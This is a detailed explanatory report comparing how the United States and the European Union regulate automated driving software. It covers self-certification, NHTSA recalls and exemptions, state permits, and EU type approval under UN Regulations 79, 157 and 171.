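# Automated driving rules in the United States and the European Union, and where AI startups locate

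## What is automated driving software, and what does a regulator decide about it?

Automated driving software steers, brakes and accelerates a road vehicle, either under human supervision or in place of a human driver. The United States and the European Union both regulate it, but at different stages. In the United States, a carmaker certifies its own vehicle and can then sell it, while in the European Union a public authority must approve the vehicle before it goes on sale.

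The same car can therefore do different things in Texas and in Bavaria. A Tesla owner in Texas can pay $99 a month for FSD (Full Self-Driving) Supervised, and the car will then drive itself through a city while the owner keeps watch. A Tesla owner in Bavaria cannot switch the system on. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved a European version in April 2026, and by early December twelve EU countries had recognised that approval, but Germany was not among them, according to Jakobi (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving*. The member states may vote on 15 December on whether to admit the system across the Union, according to the *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for road safety in Brussels. The version that RDW approved leaves out "Mad Max", an American mode that can drive far above the speed limit in some circumstances, notes Nedelea, in *Tesla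 FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*. Tesla has since renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, but this report calls both versions FSD Supervised.

### What the human must do at each level

Lawyers and engineers classify driving software on a six-level scale that SAE International, an engineering standards body, introduced in 2014. The levels are easiest to understand by what each one leaves for the person in the car to do.

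| Level | What the software does | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns, or brakes in an emergency | Drive |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed, as cruise control does | Drive, and handle everything else |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Watch the road constantly and step in at any moment |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain situations | May look away, but must take over when the system asks, usually within seconds |
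| 4 | Does all the driving within set limits, and brings the car to a safe stop by itself if something goes wrong | Nothing, inside those limits |
| 5 | Does all the driving on any road, in any conditions a normal driver could handle | Nothing |

Level 2 is driver assistance. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) calls software at Level 3 and above an automated driving system (ADS) because it performs the complete driving task. *Driving Automation Definitions* notes that the level applies to a feature, not a car, so one vehicle can offer Level 3 in a motorway queue and Level 2 everywhere else.

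The levels measure who has to be paying attention, so a higher level does not mean a more capable system. FSD Supervised, a Level 2 system, has driven through the cobbled centre of Aarhus among cyclists and café customers. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, could at its most capable follow another car in the right-hand lane of a German motorway at up to 95 km/h.

This is why the step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters more to the law than any other. Under SAE's own chart, reproduced in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), people at Levels 0 to 2 are driving even with their feet off the pedals, while people at Levels 3 to 5 are not driving even in the driver's seat. DG GROW, the European Commission's industry department, draws the same line in its *High Level Dialogue on Connected and Automated Driving (CAD)* (2024), which describes the driver as "present, engaged and responsible"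 at Level 2 and "present not engaged" at Level 3. SAE's scale has no legal force, so a legislature has to attach consequences to it.

Germany did so in 2017. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains how liability then works. The car's keeper pays the victim through compulsory insurance, whoever was at fault. The law also presumes that the driver was at fault unless he can prove due care. A Level 2 driver who was reading a newspaper cannot prove this. A Level 3 driver may lawfully turn away from the traffic, so he has a defence if he took over at once when the system asked him to or when he should have noticed that he had to. The car must record when the system was on and when it asked the driver to take over, so that a court can tell whether the driver reacted late or the software was faulty. If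 the software was at fault, the cost should pass to the manufacturer. A new EU directive on product liability, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, expressly counts software as a product.

In practice, insurers who try to recover their money from a manufacturer often fail because a software fault is hard to prove from outside, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste note. Mercedes-Benz and BMW both obtained German approval for Level 3 systems and sold them as options for around €6,000. In early 2026 they announced that they would drop these systems, citing high costs and weak demand, and BMW went back to Level 2.

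### Three bodies of law

People who complain about "the rules on self-driving cars" may have any of three bodies of law in mind, and different institutions write each.

Vehicle law sets how a car must be built and how it must perform. In the United States, the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), investigates defects and oversees recalls. Its guidance to state legislatures includes a strong request from its parent department that states leave the safety design and performance of automated systems to the federal government. The European Union makes most vehicle law for its 27 members and also applies technical regulations from WP.29, a UN forum in Geneva. National authorities, including RDW and Germany's Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), test vehicles against these common rules.

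Traffic law governs behaviour on the road, including who needs a licence, what drivers may do with their hands and eyes, and how fast they may go. It is made by the states in the US and by the member states in the European Union, which left that power with them when it regulated fully automated vehicles in 2022. A common approval for the vehicle therefore did not settle national traffic rules. *Implementation of EU 2022/1426*, a report on that regulation, concludes that member states should also amend their national rules to accommodate automated driving systems.

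Operating law covers permission to run a service, such as a driverless taxi or a freight line, and it varies considerably among US states. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compared ten US jurisdictions and found that Georgia and North Carolina require no permit specific to automated vehicles, while California requires one from its motor vehicle department and, for carrying passengers, a second from its utilities commission. Texas, long among the more permissive states, now requires an authorization too.

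For a driverless taxi firm, the three bodies of law would rank differently by difficulty in Austin and in Munich. In Austin, the vehicle needs no federal approval before it goes on the road if its maker can certify that it meets the standards. State traffic law applies to it as to any other car, though a state commission may exempt automated vehicles from particular provisions. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026) lists what the department expects of an operator running the service: an authorization, a plan for dealing with police and ambulance crews, insurance, registration, a recording device, and a vehicle able to obey traffic law. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* bars the city and other local governments from regulating automated vehicles.

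In Munich the firm would need approval for the vehicle and its software, then a decision from the state authorities on the streets where the vehicle may operate, then a passenger transport permit. It would also have to appoint a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate the car remotely. Germany passed its law for such vehicles in 2021, well before most countries, but in April 2026 the KBA reported that no vehicle in the country held a Level 4 operating licence.

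By contrast, vehicle law is the only legal obstacle for the Bavarian Tesla owner. FSD Supervised is driver assistance, so the driver remains responsible under traffic law, and nobody is offering a service. The Texan owner doesn't need a permit under the state's new scheme, because the Texas Legislature defined an automated driving system as one that operates at Level 3, 4 or 5, which excludes driver assistance.

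### Approval before release and correction after it

Under approval before release, an authority examines a product and must approve it before it can be sold. The EU uses this approach for driving features, and calls it type approval. Under correction after release, the maker puts the product on sale on its own responsibility, and the authority looks for defects once people are using it. The US uses this approach for vehicle safety, relying on self-certification by the maker, followed by crash reports, defect investigations and recalls. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) describes the difference as whether evidence accumulates in the approval file before the sale or in the reports that the regulator searches afterwards.

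An American carmaker certifies its own brakes, but it cannot sell a car until the Environmental Protection Agency has certified the car's emissions. In Europe, regulators continue to supervise a system after approving it. RDW reports in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that it raised the frequency of Tesla's mandatory reports from yearly to monthly, and that it can impose measures on the company if the data justify them.

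The basic argument for correcting software after release is that delay also harms people. If software prevents crashes, people may be hurt in crashes it would have prevented while an authority studies it. NHTSA (2016) made this official policy, promising to remove obstacles that would "prevent or delay" technologies with the potential to save lives. But that same year the agency also discussed whether to ask for power to approve automated vehicles before sale, which it acknowledged would depart from self-certification. The Niskanen Center (2016), a Washington think tank, replied that some of the powers under discussion could hold back adoption of the technology.

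Another argument is that finding rare failures takes more driving than an authority can observe before it allows a product on the road. RDW spent more than 18 months on FSD Supervised, ran over 1,000 tests of its own and drew on data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving. By about mid-June, some ten weeks after approval, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had covered around 24 million kilometres, more than thirteen times as far.

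The argument for requiring approval before sale begins with the risk to people who never bought the software. Pedestrians have not agreed to help a carmaker find its rare failures, and a recall comes too late for anyone already hurt by the defect. In a letter written for national ministers in June 2026, ETSC asked why a country should adopt a system that American federal authorities were then investigating, in one inquiry for running red lights and in another for failing to warn drivers. Those investigations can be read as supporting either side, since they show the American method finding problems, but only after the problems had reached public roads.

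ETSC also complained that the public could see no evidence for RDW's claim that the system makes roads safer. RDW answers that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during type approval, and that it cannot always publish the details. This is a weakness of approving systems before release, at least as it is done now. The authority may know more on the day of release than its American counterpart does, but everyone else has to trust its conclusions without seeing the evidence.

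Much of the dispute is about how many dangerous faults a test programme catches before release, and how much harm a good feature would prevent if it were released months sooner. Nobody has measured either quantity well, and both will differ between a Level 2 system, where an attentive driver can catch some errors, and a driverless car.

### Software that changes after the sale

Both methods were developed around hardware. An authority can test a braking system on a few sample cars and reasonably assume that the rest of the production run will stop in the same distance for years. It cannot assume the same of driving software, because the maker can replace it overnight through an over-the-air update, a new version that the car downloads wirelessly. The next morning, the car may handle junctions differently from the one that an authority tested or a maker certified. Ahsan and colleagues argue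 that one-time approvals are ill suited to such systems, because updates change behaviour in ways that periodic certification cannot track.

In Europe, changes to a system raise the question of which version the authority approved. Drive Pilot began with a limit of 60 km/h, and Mercedes-Benz needed a further approval from the KBA to raise it to 95. Tesla has changed FSD Supervised while the member states consider it, cutting the amount by which the car may exceed the speed limit from 50 per cent to 10 and making drivers hold the wheel above 130 km/h. On 10 November the Netherlands submitted a revised list of changes, so the system that goes to a vote will differ from the one that RDW approved in April.

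Software updates are easier under the American method because the maker needs no permission for the next version. Makers can also repair a whole fleet quickly over a wireless link. But a maker's promise that a car met the standards when it left the factory covers less and less of what the car does later. In 2016 NHTSA discussed having authority over software changes after sale, and the Niskanen Center objected to that too.

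Software also lets a maker sell the same car with different behaviour in each market. RDW warns that the American and European versions of FSD Supervised are not directly comparable. Crash figures from one market are therefore weak evidence about the software's safety in the other.

### Four things "location" can mean

If Texas lets a company launch while Bavaria makes it wait, whether the company goes to Texas depends on what "go" means. The word could refer to the location of at least four things: the legal seat (the country whose company law governs the parent firm), the engineering (where most of the people who write the software work), the road testing, and the commercial service (where customers buy the feature or pay for rides).

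A startup can put these in different places. It might register its parent company in Delaware to suit American investors, keep its engineers in Munich, test in Arizona and sell its first rides in Dubai. Moving the legal parent, head office or sales abroad while leaving the engineers at home is a partial relocation, though a newspaper may well report it as a departure.

The three bodies of law affect these choices to different degrees. Vehicle law applies to the product wherever the firm is based. Tesla, an American company, for example, obtained its European approval from the Dutch authorities. A startup that wants to sell in Bavaria needs the same European approval whether it is based in Munich or Austin. Location matters more for testing and commercial service, because these happen on particular roads under particular permits. In Germany, a firm needs permission from the KBA to test automated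 functions that are still in development. German law also requires anyone who carries paying passengers to have a place of business in Germany, which gives those firms a reason to locate there.

Engineering is the hardest of the four to connect with driving rules, because developers on either continent can write code without an authority's approval. Rules could still indirectly affect where engineers work, if developers need to work near the test fleet or if investors prefer companies that can enter a market early. A list of firms that launched first in America is not enough evidence that this happens.

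## How is driving software released in the United States?

Congress set up the American system in the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. The Act lets the federal government write safety standards for vehicles, forbids anyone to sell a new vehicle that fails them, and leaves the maker to certify that a vehicle passes. The maker does this with a permanent label, usually on the frame of the driver's door, and does not have to send NHTSA test results first. The agency buys a sample of new cars each year and tests them. A maker faces fines and a recall if it certifies a car that reasonable care would have shown to fail a standard.

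The Act gives NHTSA a separate power over defects. Even if a car meets every standard, its maker must tell the owners about any defect that puts people at unreasonable risk and repair it free of charge. NHTSA has relied mostly on this power to deal with driving software, because the standards hardly cover it.

### Why the standards miss the driving

The Act requires a federal standard (an FMVSS) to meet a need for safety, be practicable and use objective terms. In practice, "objective" means that a laboratory can repeat the maker's test and get the same result. Stopping distance is easy to test this way. In the basic test of FMVSS No. 135, the brake standard, a car travelling at 100 km/h must stop within 70 metres. It is much harder to write a repeatable test of whether software should have braked for a particular cyclist at a particular junction. When NHTSA proposed changes to the brake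 standard in June 2026, it treated the choice of when to brake as "an independent question" about the automated system, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

A few standards cover software that acts on the brakes. NHTSA has required stability control for years, and in 2024 it adopted a standard for automatic emergency braking. Neither standard covers ordinary driving, such as changing lanes, giving way or obeying a red light.

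Federal law regulates a car's physical controls more than its driving software. A maker can certify a car that has the usual steering wheel, pedals and mirrors, and no federal standard prevents it from then adding software that drives the car through a city. This applies both to FSD Supervised, a Level 2 system, and to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi firm, which uses conventional cars with added sensors. A company that removes the steering wheel needs federal permission, even if its software drives better.

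In March 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but can only make recommendations, reported on two fatal crashes involving Level 2 systems. It blamed the drivers for relying too heavily on the software and recommended that NHTSA write safety regulations for such systems. NHTSA had not responded by the summer, according to Covington.

### A driver-assistance feature, from upload to recall

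Releasing a Level 2 feature takes few legal steps. The company writes the software, tests it as much as it thinks necessary, and sends it to customers' cars over the air. Tesla needed no federal approval to give an early version of FSD to a small group of owners in October 2020, or to open the system to any buyer in North America two years later.

NHTSA can still step in early by demanding information. It usually does this with a special order, a letter that a company must answer or face daily fines. The best-known case involves comma.ai, a Californian startup founded by the hacker George Hotz. In 2016 it planned to sell the comma one, a $999 kit that added motorway driver assistance to certain Honda and Acura cars. In late October NHTSA sent a special order asking how the kit worked, which cars it fitted and how the company had tested it. NHTSA also urged Hotz to delay the launch until he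 could be sure the product was safe. He had about two weeks to reply, with fines of up to $21,000 a day if he did not.

Hotz cancelled the product the next day and wrote that dealing with regulators and lawyers "isn't worth it". The order did not ban the kit, though people often cite it as a case of a regulator killing a startup's product, and a company about to sell such a kit ought to have had answers to most of the questions. But comma.ai, unlike a large carmaker, had no department to handle such letters, so the same demand was a much larger burden relative to its size. About a month later comma.ai released its software, openpilot, as free, open-source code. It later sold devices on which owners could install openpilot themselves, and it stayed in California.

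Before 2021, once a feature was on the road, NHTSA learned of crashes from the press, the police or companies that chose to report them. In 2021 it issued the Standing General Order, which requires named carmakers, suppliers and operators to report, on an ongoing basis, crashes involving automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance. A Level 2 crash can be reportable if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

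NHTSA loosened the order in April 2025, effective that June. *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency stopped requiring reports of the kinds of crashes that had seldom led to follow-up, reports of the same crash from several companies, and monthly reports from companies with nothing to report. Companies still have to report most of the crashes they had to report before. From June to the end of 2025, the agency received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 systems. By July 2026, its follow-up had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

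The reports can help find suspicious patterns, but they are a poor measure of safety. Most companies do not report how many miles their automated vehicles drove, so nobody can calculate a crash rate, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, complained in Fortune (2026). Companies also differ in which crashes they report. Driverless taxi firms report scrapes that a human driver would never mention, while a carmaker whose cars send it little data may not learn of a Level 2 crash at all.

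A pattern of crashes can lead NHTSA to open a defect investigation, which begins with a preliminary evaluation and may move to an engineering analysis. In May 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Avride, a company running automated cars in Texas, after reading its crash reports and watching footage. The crashes raised doubts about how the software changed lanes and how it responded to other cars and to objects partly blocking the lane. If investigators find a defect, NHTSA can order a recall, but the company usually files one itself to avoid a legal fight.

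### The Autopilot recall of December 2023

Autopilot was Tesla's older and simpler Level 2 system, and its best-known part, Autosteer, kept the car in its lane. In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation after 11 crashes in which Teslas using such features had come upon emergency vehicles stopped at the roadside. It moved to an engineering analysis in June 2022 and eventually reviewed 956 crashes. The agency's main concern was that Tesla let drivers use Autosteer freely, including on roads for which it was not intended, but did little to check that they were watching. Investigators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse had apparently played a part.

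Tesla did not accept this analysis, but in December 2023 it filed a recall covering about two million cars, nearly every Tesla on American roads. It fixed the cars remotely with a software update that made the warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver switched on Autosteer away from motorways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

In April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation and immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the new software were still crashing. The agency also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

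The case shows that a defect investigation can deal with matters that no standard covers, such as the design of checks on a driver's attention. Another Tesla recall, in February 2023, concerned the driving itself, because an early version of FSD could go through junctions unlawfully. In 2026, NHTSA was investigating FSD Supervised under the same power. But the Autopilot recall came 28 months after the investigation opened. Tesla could keep selling the feature in the meantime, and it designed the remedy itself.

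Recalls can go much faster when one company owns and runs every car. On 20 June 2026 an empty taxi belonging to Zoox, Amazon's driverless car company, drove into a fire scene that had heavy smoke and no cones around it. The car braked hard, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. Nobody was hurt. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) records that the company notified NHTSA five days later and decided on 7 July, 17 days after the event, to file a recall. Zoox could update its whole fleet of 105 vehicles without asking customers, though it was also under pressure from NHTSA, which in July sent developers a stern letter about driverless cars obstructing firefighters and police.

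### A taxi without a steering wheel

Zoox's vehicle has two rows of seats facing each other and no steering wheel or pedals. In 2022 Zoox self-certified, as any carmaker does, that the vehicle met every federal standard. NHTSA disagreed and opened an investigation. In its view, several standards require hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors even when no human will ever drive. Zoox maintained in a later letter that it had read the standards reasonably and in good faith, but recognised that the agency disagreed.

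NHTSA and Zoox settled the dispute in August 2025. The agency gave Zoox a special exemption for demonstrations and closed its investigation, and Zoox had to remove its claims of compliance from the vehicles. Special exemptions allow research and demonstrations with vehicles that do not meet the standards, and Zoox used its exemption to offer free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco. From 2016 through 2025, NHTSA issued special exemptions for more than 460 imported automated vehicles. Until April 2025 it considered only imported vehicles, so a company that built its prototypes abroad could get them onto American roads more easily than Zoox, which builds in California. NHTSA now acknowledges that this hindered companies that wanted to do research or manufacturing in the United States.

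To charge fares, Zoox needed a general exemption, known as Part 555 after the relevant part of the federal regulations. An applicant must show at least one of four things:

- that meeting the standard would cause it substantial economic hardship, after it has tried in good faith to comply;
- that the exemption would help to develop or test a new safety feature at least as safe as the standard;
- that it would help to develop a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering safety;
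- that the standard would keep a vehicle off the market whose overall safety is at least equal to that of a compliant one.

NHTSA must also find that the exemption serves the public interest and invite comments before it decides. The Act limits an exemption to 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months and to two years, though it can be renewed. These limits do not apply to hardship exemptions, which only small manufacturers can get.

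For years the exemption process worked badly for driverless vehicles. NHTSA granted Nuro an exemption in 2020 for a small delivery vehicle that carries no people. General Motors applied in 2022 for the Origin, a shuttle without a steering wheel developed by its subsidiary Cruise, but withdrew its application two years later without having received a decision. The delays were partly because NHTSA tried to write one fixed set of conditions for a vehicle's whole life, although its software would change many times.

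NHTSA revised its exemption procedure in June 2025. An exemption now has one permanent condition, that the vehicles stay under oversight. The details go into separate "operational authorizations", which the agency can widen or tighten. A company can start in a small area and later ask for a larger one.

Zoox applied for an exemption in September 2025. According to Covington, more than a hundred comments arrived by the April 2026 deadline, including support from disability groups and Mothers Against Drunk Driving and criticism from trade unions. NHTSA granted the application on the fourth ground, overall safety. The exemption covers parts of eight standards, including those for wipers, mirrors, brakes and crash protection, and runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 (NHTSA, 2026).

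Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the two years but may not sell any to the public. It must also use only remote operators based in the United States, publish maps of where the vehicles run, and report crashes and inappropriate stops, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026). Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, said the agency could withdraw the exemption if it saw major safety problems. Zoox planned to start charging for rides in Las Vegas in August, according to *Amazon's Zoox cleared for paid rides in steering-wheel-free robotaxis* (Vimal, 2026). It still needed state approval to charge fares in California.

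The United States does require approval before release for some vehicles, and this case took about ten months. RDW spent more than 18 months on FSD Supervised, but the two authorities examined different things. NHTSA mainly asked whether a car without mirrors and pedals protects people as well as one with them. Morrison was confident about the vehicle's equipment but more cautious about its driving, which he said the agency still wanted to check through the conditions.

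### Rewriting the standards

Zoox's exemption expires in 2028. The Transportation Department plans to change the standards so that no company needs an exemption to leave out a steering wheel. It announced this plan in April 2025 as part of its AV Framework, a programme to remove regulatory barriers to automated vehicles while keeping existing operations safe.

Adapting the rules to automated vehicles is slow because they assume a human driver throughout. NHTSA did not finish studying how 81 standards apply to these vehicles until December 2025. A 2022 rule adjusted the wording of several crash protection standards for vehicles without a driver's seat, but it set no requirements for how software drives, as the law firm Sidley points out.

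In March 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop the requirements for a gear display and for windscreen wiping and defrosting in automated vehicles without manual controls. In April it proposed to allow the tyre information label, which must go on the driver's side, to go on the left side of cars that have no driver's side. In June it proposed that vehicles only software can drive would no longer need a brake pedal, but would still have to stop within the same distance. NHTSA also plans to revise the standards for mirrors, dashboard controls, stability control and sun visors. Once it has finished, exemptions for individual vehicles "may no longer be necessary", according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

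On 23 October 2026 the agency proposed letting makers fit four to eight steady cyan lamps, at least 15 inches above the ground, to show other road users when nobody inside has to watch the road, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (2026). The proposal would also remove some manual controls. Carter (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, suspected that the agency had Tesla's interests in mind. Tesla has begun producing the Cybercab, a car with no steering wheel or pedals, and by the end of July had not explained how it would get federal clearance. But the changes would also help at least one of Tesla's rivals, Zoox, whose vehicle has no steering wheel either.

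A different federal rule held back driverless lorries. When a lorry breaks down, its driver must put out warning triangles around it within ten minutes, and a driverless lorry has nobody to do so. Reason's *The Trump Administration Waives Obscure Safety Rule Blocking Driverless Trucks* (2025) called the rule a de facto ban. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates road haulage, refused to exempt Waymo and the lorry developer Aurora in December 2024, and Aurora sued. After the change of government, the FMCSA granted a waiver in October 2025 and kept extending it for a few months at a time. In October 2026, just before the last extension ran out, it granted a five-year exemption that lets qualifying lorries use flashing beacons on the cab instead. *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that an association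 of independent lorry drivers questioned whether the beacons are as safe as the triangles.

These changes remove requirements that make little sense without a driver, but none adds a test of the software. In December 2024, the previous administration proposed a modest step toward testing it with AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which companies would have submitted their automated vehicles to federal review and reporting. NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026. Industry comments had suggested that few companies would join, and safety advocates had objected that a voluntary programme was too weak.

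NHTSA intends to write a binding standard for how automated systems drive. It announced the work in March 2026 and is funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather the data. It plans to define the driving skills that software must have and find objective, repeatable tests for them. The difficulty of devising such tests is why existing standards don't cover driving. Morrison expects the first new standards by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029. The Unified Agenda, the government's list of planned rules, classes the project as deregulatory, on the reasoning that one national test would replace a "patchwork" of state laws. Congress is considering bills with similar aims, including the SELF DRIVE Act.

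### State permits

Until a national test exists, each state decides whether a driverless service may operate, and states differ in how much they require beforehand.

| | California | Arizona | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The motor vehicle department (DMV) and, for passenger services, the Public Utilities Commission | The transportation department | The motor vehicle department |
| What the company needs | Separate DMV permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, then commission permits to carry passengers and to charge them | A written statement that the vehicle meets federal law or has an exemption, can obey traffic law and can stop safely by itself, a plan for dealing with police, and a ride-hailing permit for paid trips | Since 2026, a state authorization, which rests largely on the company's own statements |
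| How the state can stop it | Either agency can suspend its permits | The state can order the company off the road | The department can suspend or restrict the authorization |

California's system is the closest of the three to European type approval, because a company must satisfy officials at each stage before it moves to the next. Arizona and Texas let companies certify the service themselves, as federal rules let manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Even so, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state about a week after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe.

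Cruise is the clearest example of a state's power. In August 2023 California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a woman in the city and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as its software followed its routine for pulling over after a collision.

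The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, mainly because it considered the vehicles unsafe for the public and said Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, Cruise had at first shown officials video of the impact but not of the dragging, though Cruise disputed this. On 26 October Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country, including in Texas and Arizona, where no authority had ordered it to. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how their software behaves after a crash.

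The DMV could act within 22 days because Cruise needed a DMV permit to operate. NHTSA had issued no permit it could withdraw, so it had to rely on investigations, the recall and the crash reports. Cruise had left the dragging out of the reports it filed under the Standing General Order, and in September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, which had never resumed driverless service.

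## How is driving software approved in the European Union?

Type approval in the European Union resembles California's permits, but it applies to the vehicle itself and to every model on sale. Under *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), an authority has samples of a vehicle type tested and certifies that the type meets the rules. The authority's certificate covers every car the maker builds to match that type, and the maker issues a certificate of conformity with each one. European makers therefore certify their own cars, as American makers do, but only as matching a type that an authority has already approved.

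### One application, valid in 27 countries

Each member state appoints an approval authority, such as the KBA in Germany or RDW in the Netherlands. The authority decides whether to approve a vehicle, but much of the testing is done by technical services, the laboratories and inspection bodies that it designates. Many are private companies, such as Germany's TÜV firms. Both the authority and the technical service may demand access to a vehicle's software and algorithms, and documents on how the maker developed them. If the authority finds a serious safety risk, it must refuse approval even if the vehicle meets every written requirement.

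A maker usually collects separate certificates for the brakes, the steering, the lights and so on, and then applies for approval of the whole car. A driving feature gets its certificate the same way, as one system within the car. Once the whole car is approved, no member state may prohibit, restrict or impede its sale or registration, except through a safeguard procedure for vehicles that turn out to be dangerous or to break the rules. An approval from Luxembourg therefore has the same effect as one from Germany.

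The maker chooses which country to apply in, and can pick the authority it expects to be quickest or most helpful. It needs no factory or head office in that country, and a maker from outside the Union only has to appoint a representative inside it. However, a maker may apply to only one authority for each type. If that authority refuses the application or the maker withdraws it, the maker cannot apply for approval of the same type in another country.

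Makers also pay the authorities' fees, which critics worry could make the authorities lenient. The worry grew after 2015, when American regulators exposed Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests, which European authorities had missed. The 2018 regulation therefore added more checks after sale. Each country must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new ones registered the year before, and no fewer than five. The European Commission can test cars itself and fine a company up to €30,000 per vehicle.

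A maker must report any change to the details in its approval file. The authority then decides whether the existing approval can stand without new tests, whether more tests are needed, or whether the maker must apply for a new approval. Whether a driving software update must be reported depends largely on how precisely the file describes the system's behaviour. If the update changes nothing in the file, the maker can release it without the authority's approval, as in the United States.

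### Regulation 79 and hands on the wheel

The 2018 regulation mostly sets out procedure. The technical requirements for driving features come largely from UN Regulations, which WP.29 adopts in Geneva under a 1958 agreement that the United States never joined. Countries that apply a UN Regulation accept each other's approvals under it.

Older versions of Regulation 79, on steering, let software steer by itself only at speeds up to about 10 km/h. Otherwise, software could only help a driver who remained in primary control. WP.29 added rules for lane keeping and then, in 2018, for automated lane changes, both with tight numerical limits.

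In a passenger car, the lane-keeping function may not produce more than 3 metres per second squared of sideways acceleration. Since this acceleration equals the square of the speed divided by the radius of the bend, the tightest bend the software can take has a radius of about 260 metres at 100 km/h and about 65 metres at 50 km/h. In a tighter bend, it has to slow down or leave the steering to the driver, even if the tyres have plenty of grip left. If the driver lets go of the wheel, the car must give a warning after 15 seconds, sound an alarm by 30 seconds, and switch the function off within another 30 seconds.

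The 2018 text allowed automated lane changes only on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between the two directions and at least two lanes each way. The driver had to start every lane change with the indicator while holding the wheel, and the car had to begin crossing the line three to five seconds later. If no gap opened in that time, the driver had to start again. American drivers could use cars that changed lanes without being told to, but a European maker could not get that function approved under this regulation. The text defined hands-off steering and lane changes started by the system, but set no requirements that a maker could meet to get them approved. It had no category for turning at a junction.

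These limits made European driver assistance predictable and rather clumsy. Writing such specific requirements also carries a risk, because each one reflects what its drafters thought sensible for the systems that existed at the time.

### Regulation 157 and the driver who may look away

WP.29 adopted Regulation 157, its first binding rule for Level 3, in June 2020. It covers automated lane keeping, in which the car holds its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead. At first it applied only up to 60 km/h on motorway-type roads, which in practice meant traffic jams. An amendment in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h and let the software change lanes.

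Because a Level 3 driver is not watching the road, the regulation requires the software to avoid any collision that a competent and careful human driver could avoid. For cars that cut in ahead, it models such a driver as starting to brake about three-quarters of a second after perceiving the danger. It also sets following distances, such as 1.6 seconds, or about 27 metres, at 60 km/h.

The car must check that the driver is in the seat, belted and able to respond. When it approaches the limits of what it can handle, it prompts the driver to take over. If the driver does nothing for at least ten seconds, the car slows down and stops by itself. National traffic law determines whether the driver may read a newspaper while the car is driving itself.

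### Regulation 171 and the end of hands on the wheel

By the early 2020s, manufacturers had Level 2 systems that could do far more than Regulation 79 allowed. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts WP.29, was meant to fill this gap. It took effect in September 2024 and covers driver control assistance systems (DCAS). Because it sets general requirements rather than separate rules for each function, it can cover features not anticipated in Regulation 79.

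The regulation has three strengths of requirement. The system "shall" do some things in every test. It "shall aim to" do others, because traffic or weather may prevent them. Where a test would show little, it "shall be designed to" behave in a certain way, and the authority checks the design. The maker declares how its system works, and the authority audits the maker's documents, tests the car on a track and on public roads, and receives reports once customers are driving it. European authorities can approve driving behaviour now because they may rely partly on judgement, whereas NHTSA needs objective tests before it can set a standard for driving. As a result, two European authorities could judge the same system differently, and a maker cannot be sure in advance that it will pass.

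WP.29 has developed the regulation in phases.

| Version | Progress | Who may start a manoeuvre | Where hands may come off the wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | In force since September 2024 | The driver starts or confirms it | Nowhere |
| 01 series of amendments | Adopted in 2025 | The system, on motorways | Motorways |
| 02 series of amendments | Sent to WP.29 for a vote in June 2026 | The system, on all roads | Motorways |

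UN amendments take at least six months to enter into force, so even a text adopted in June could not apply before about the turn of the year. In a city, the 02 series would let a car overtake or turn without the driver's confirmation, but the driver would have to keep their hands on the wheel. None of the three versions covers hands-off city driving in which the car chooses its own manoeuvres.

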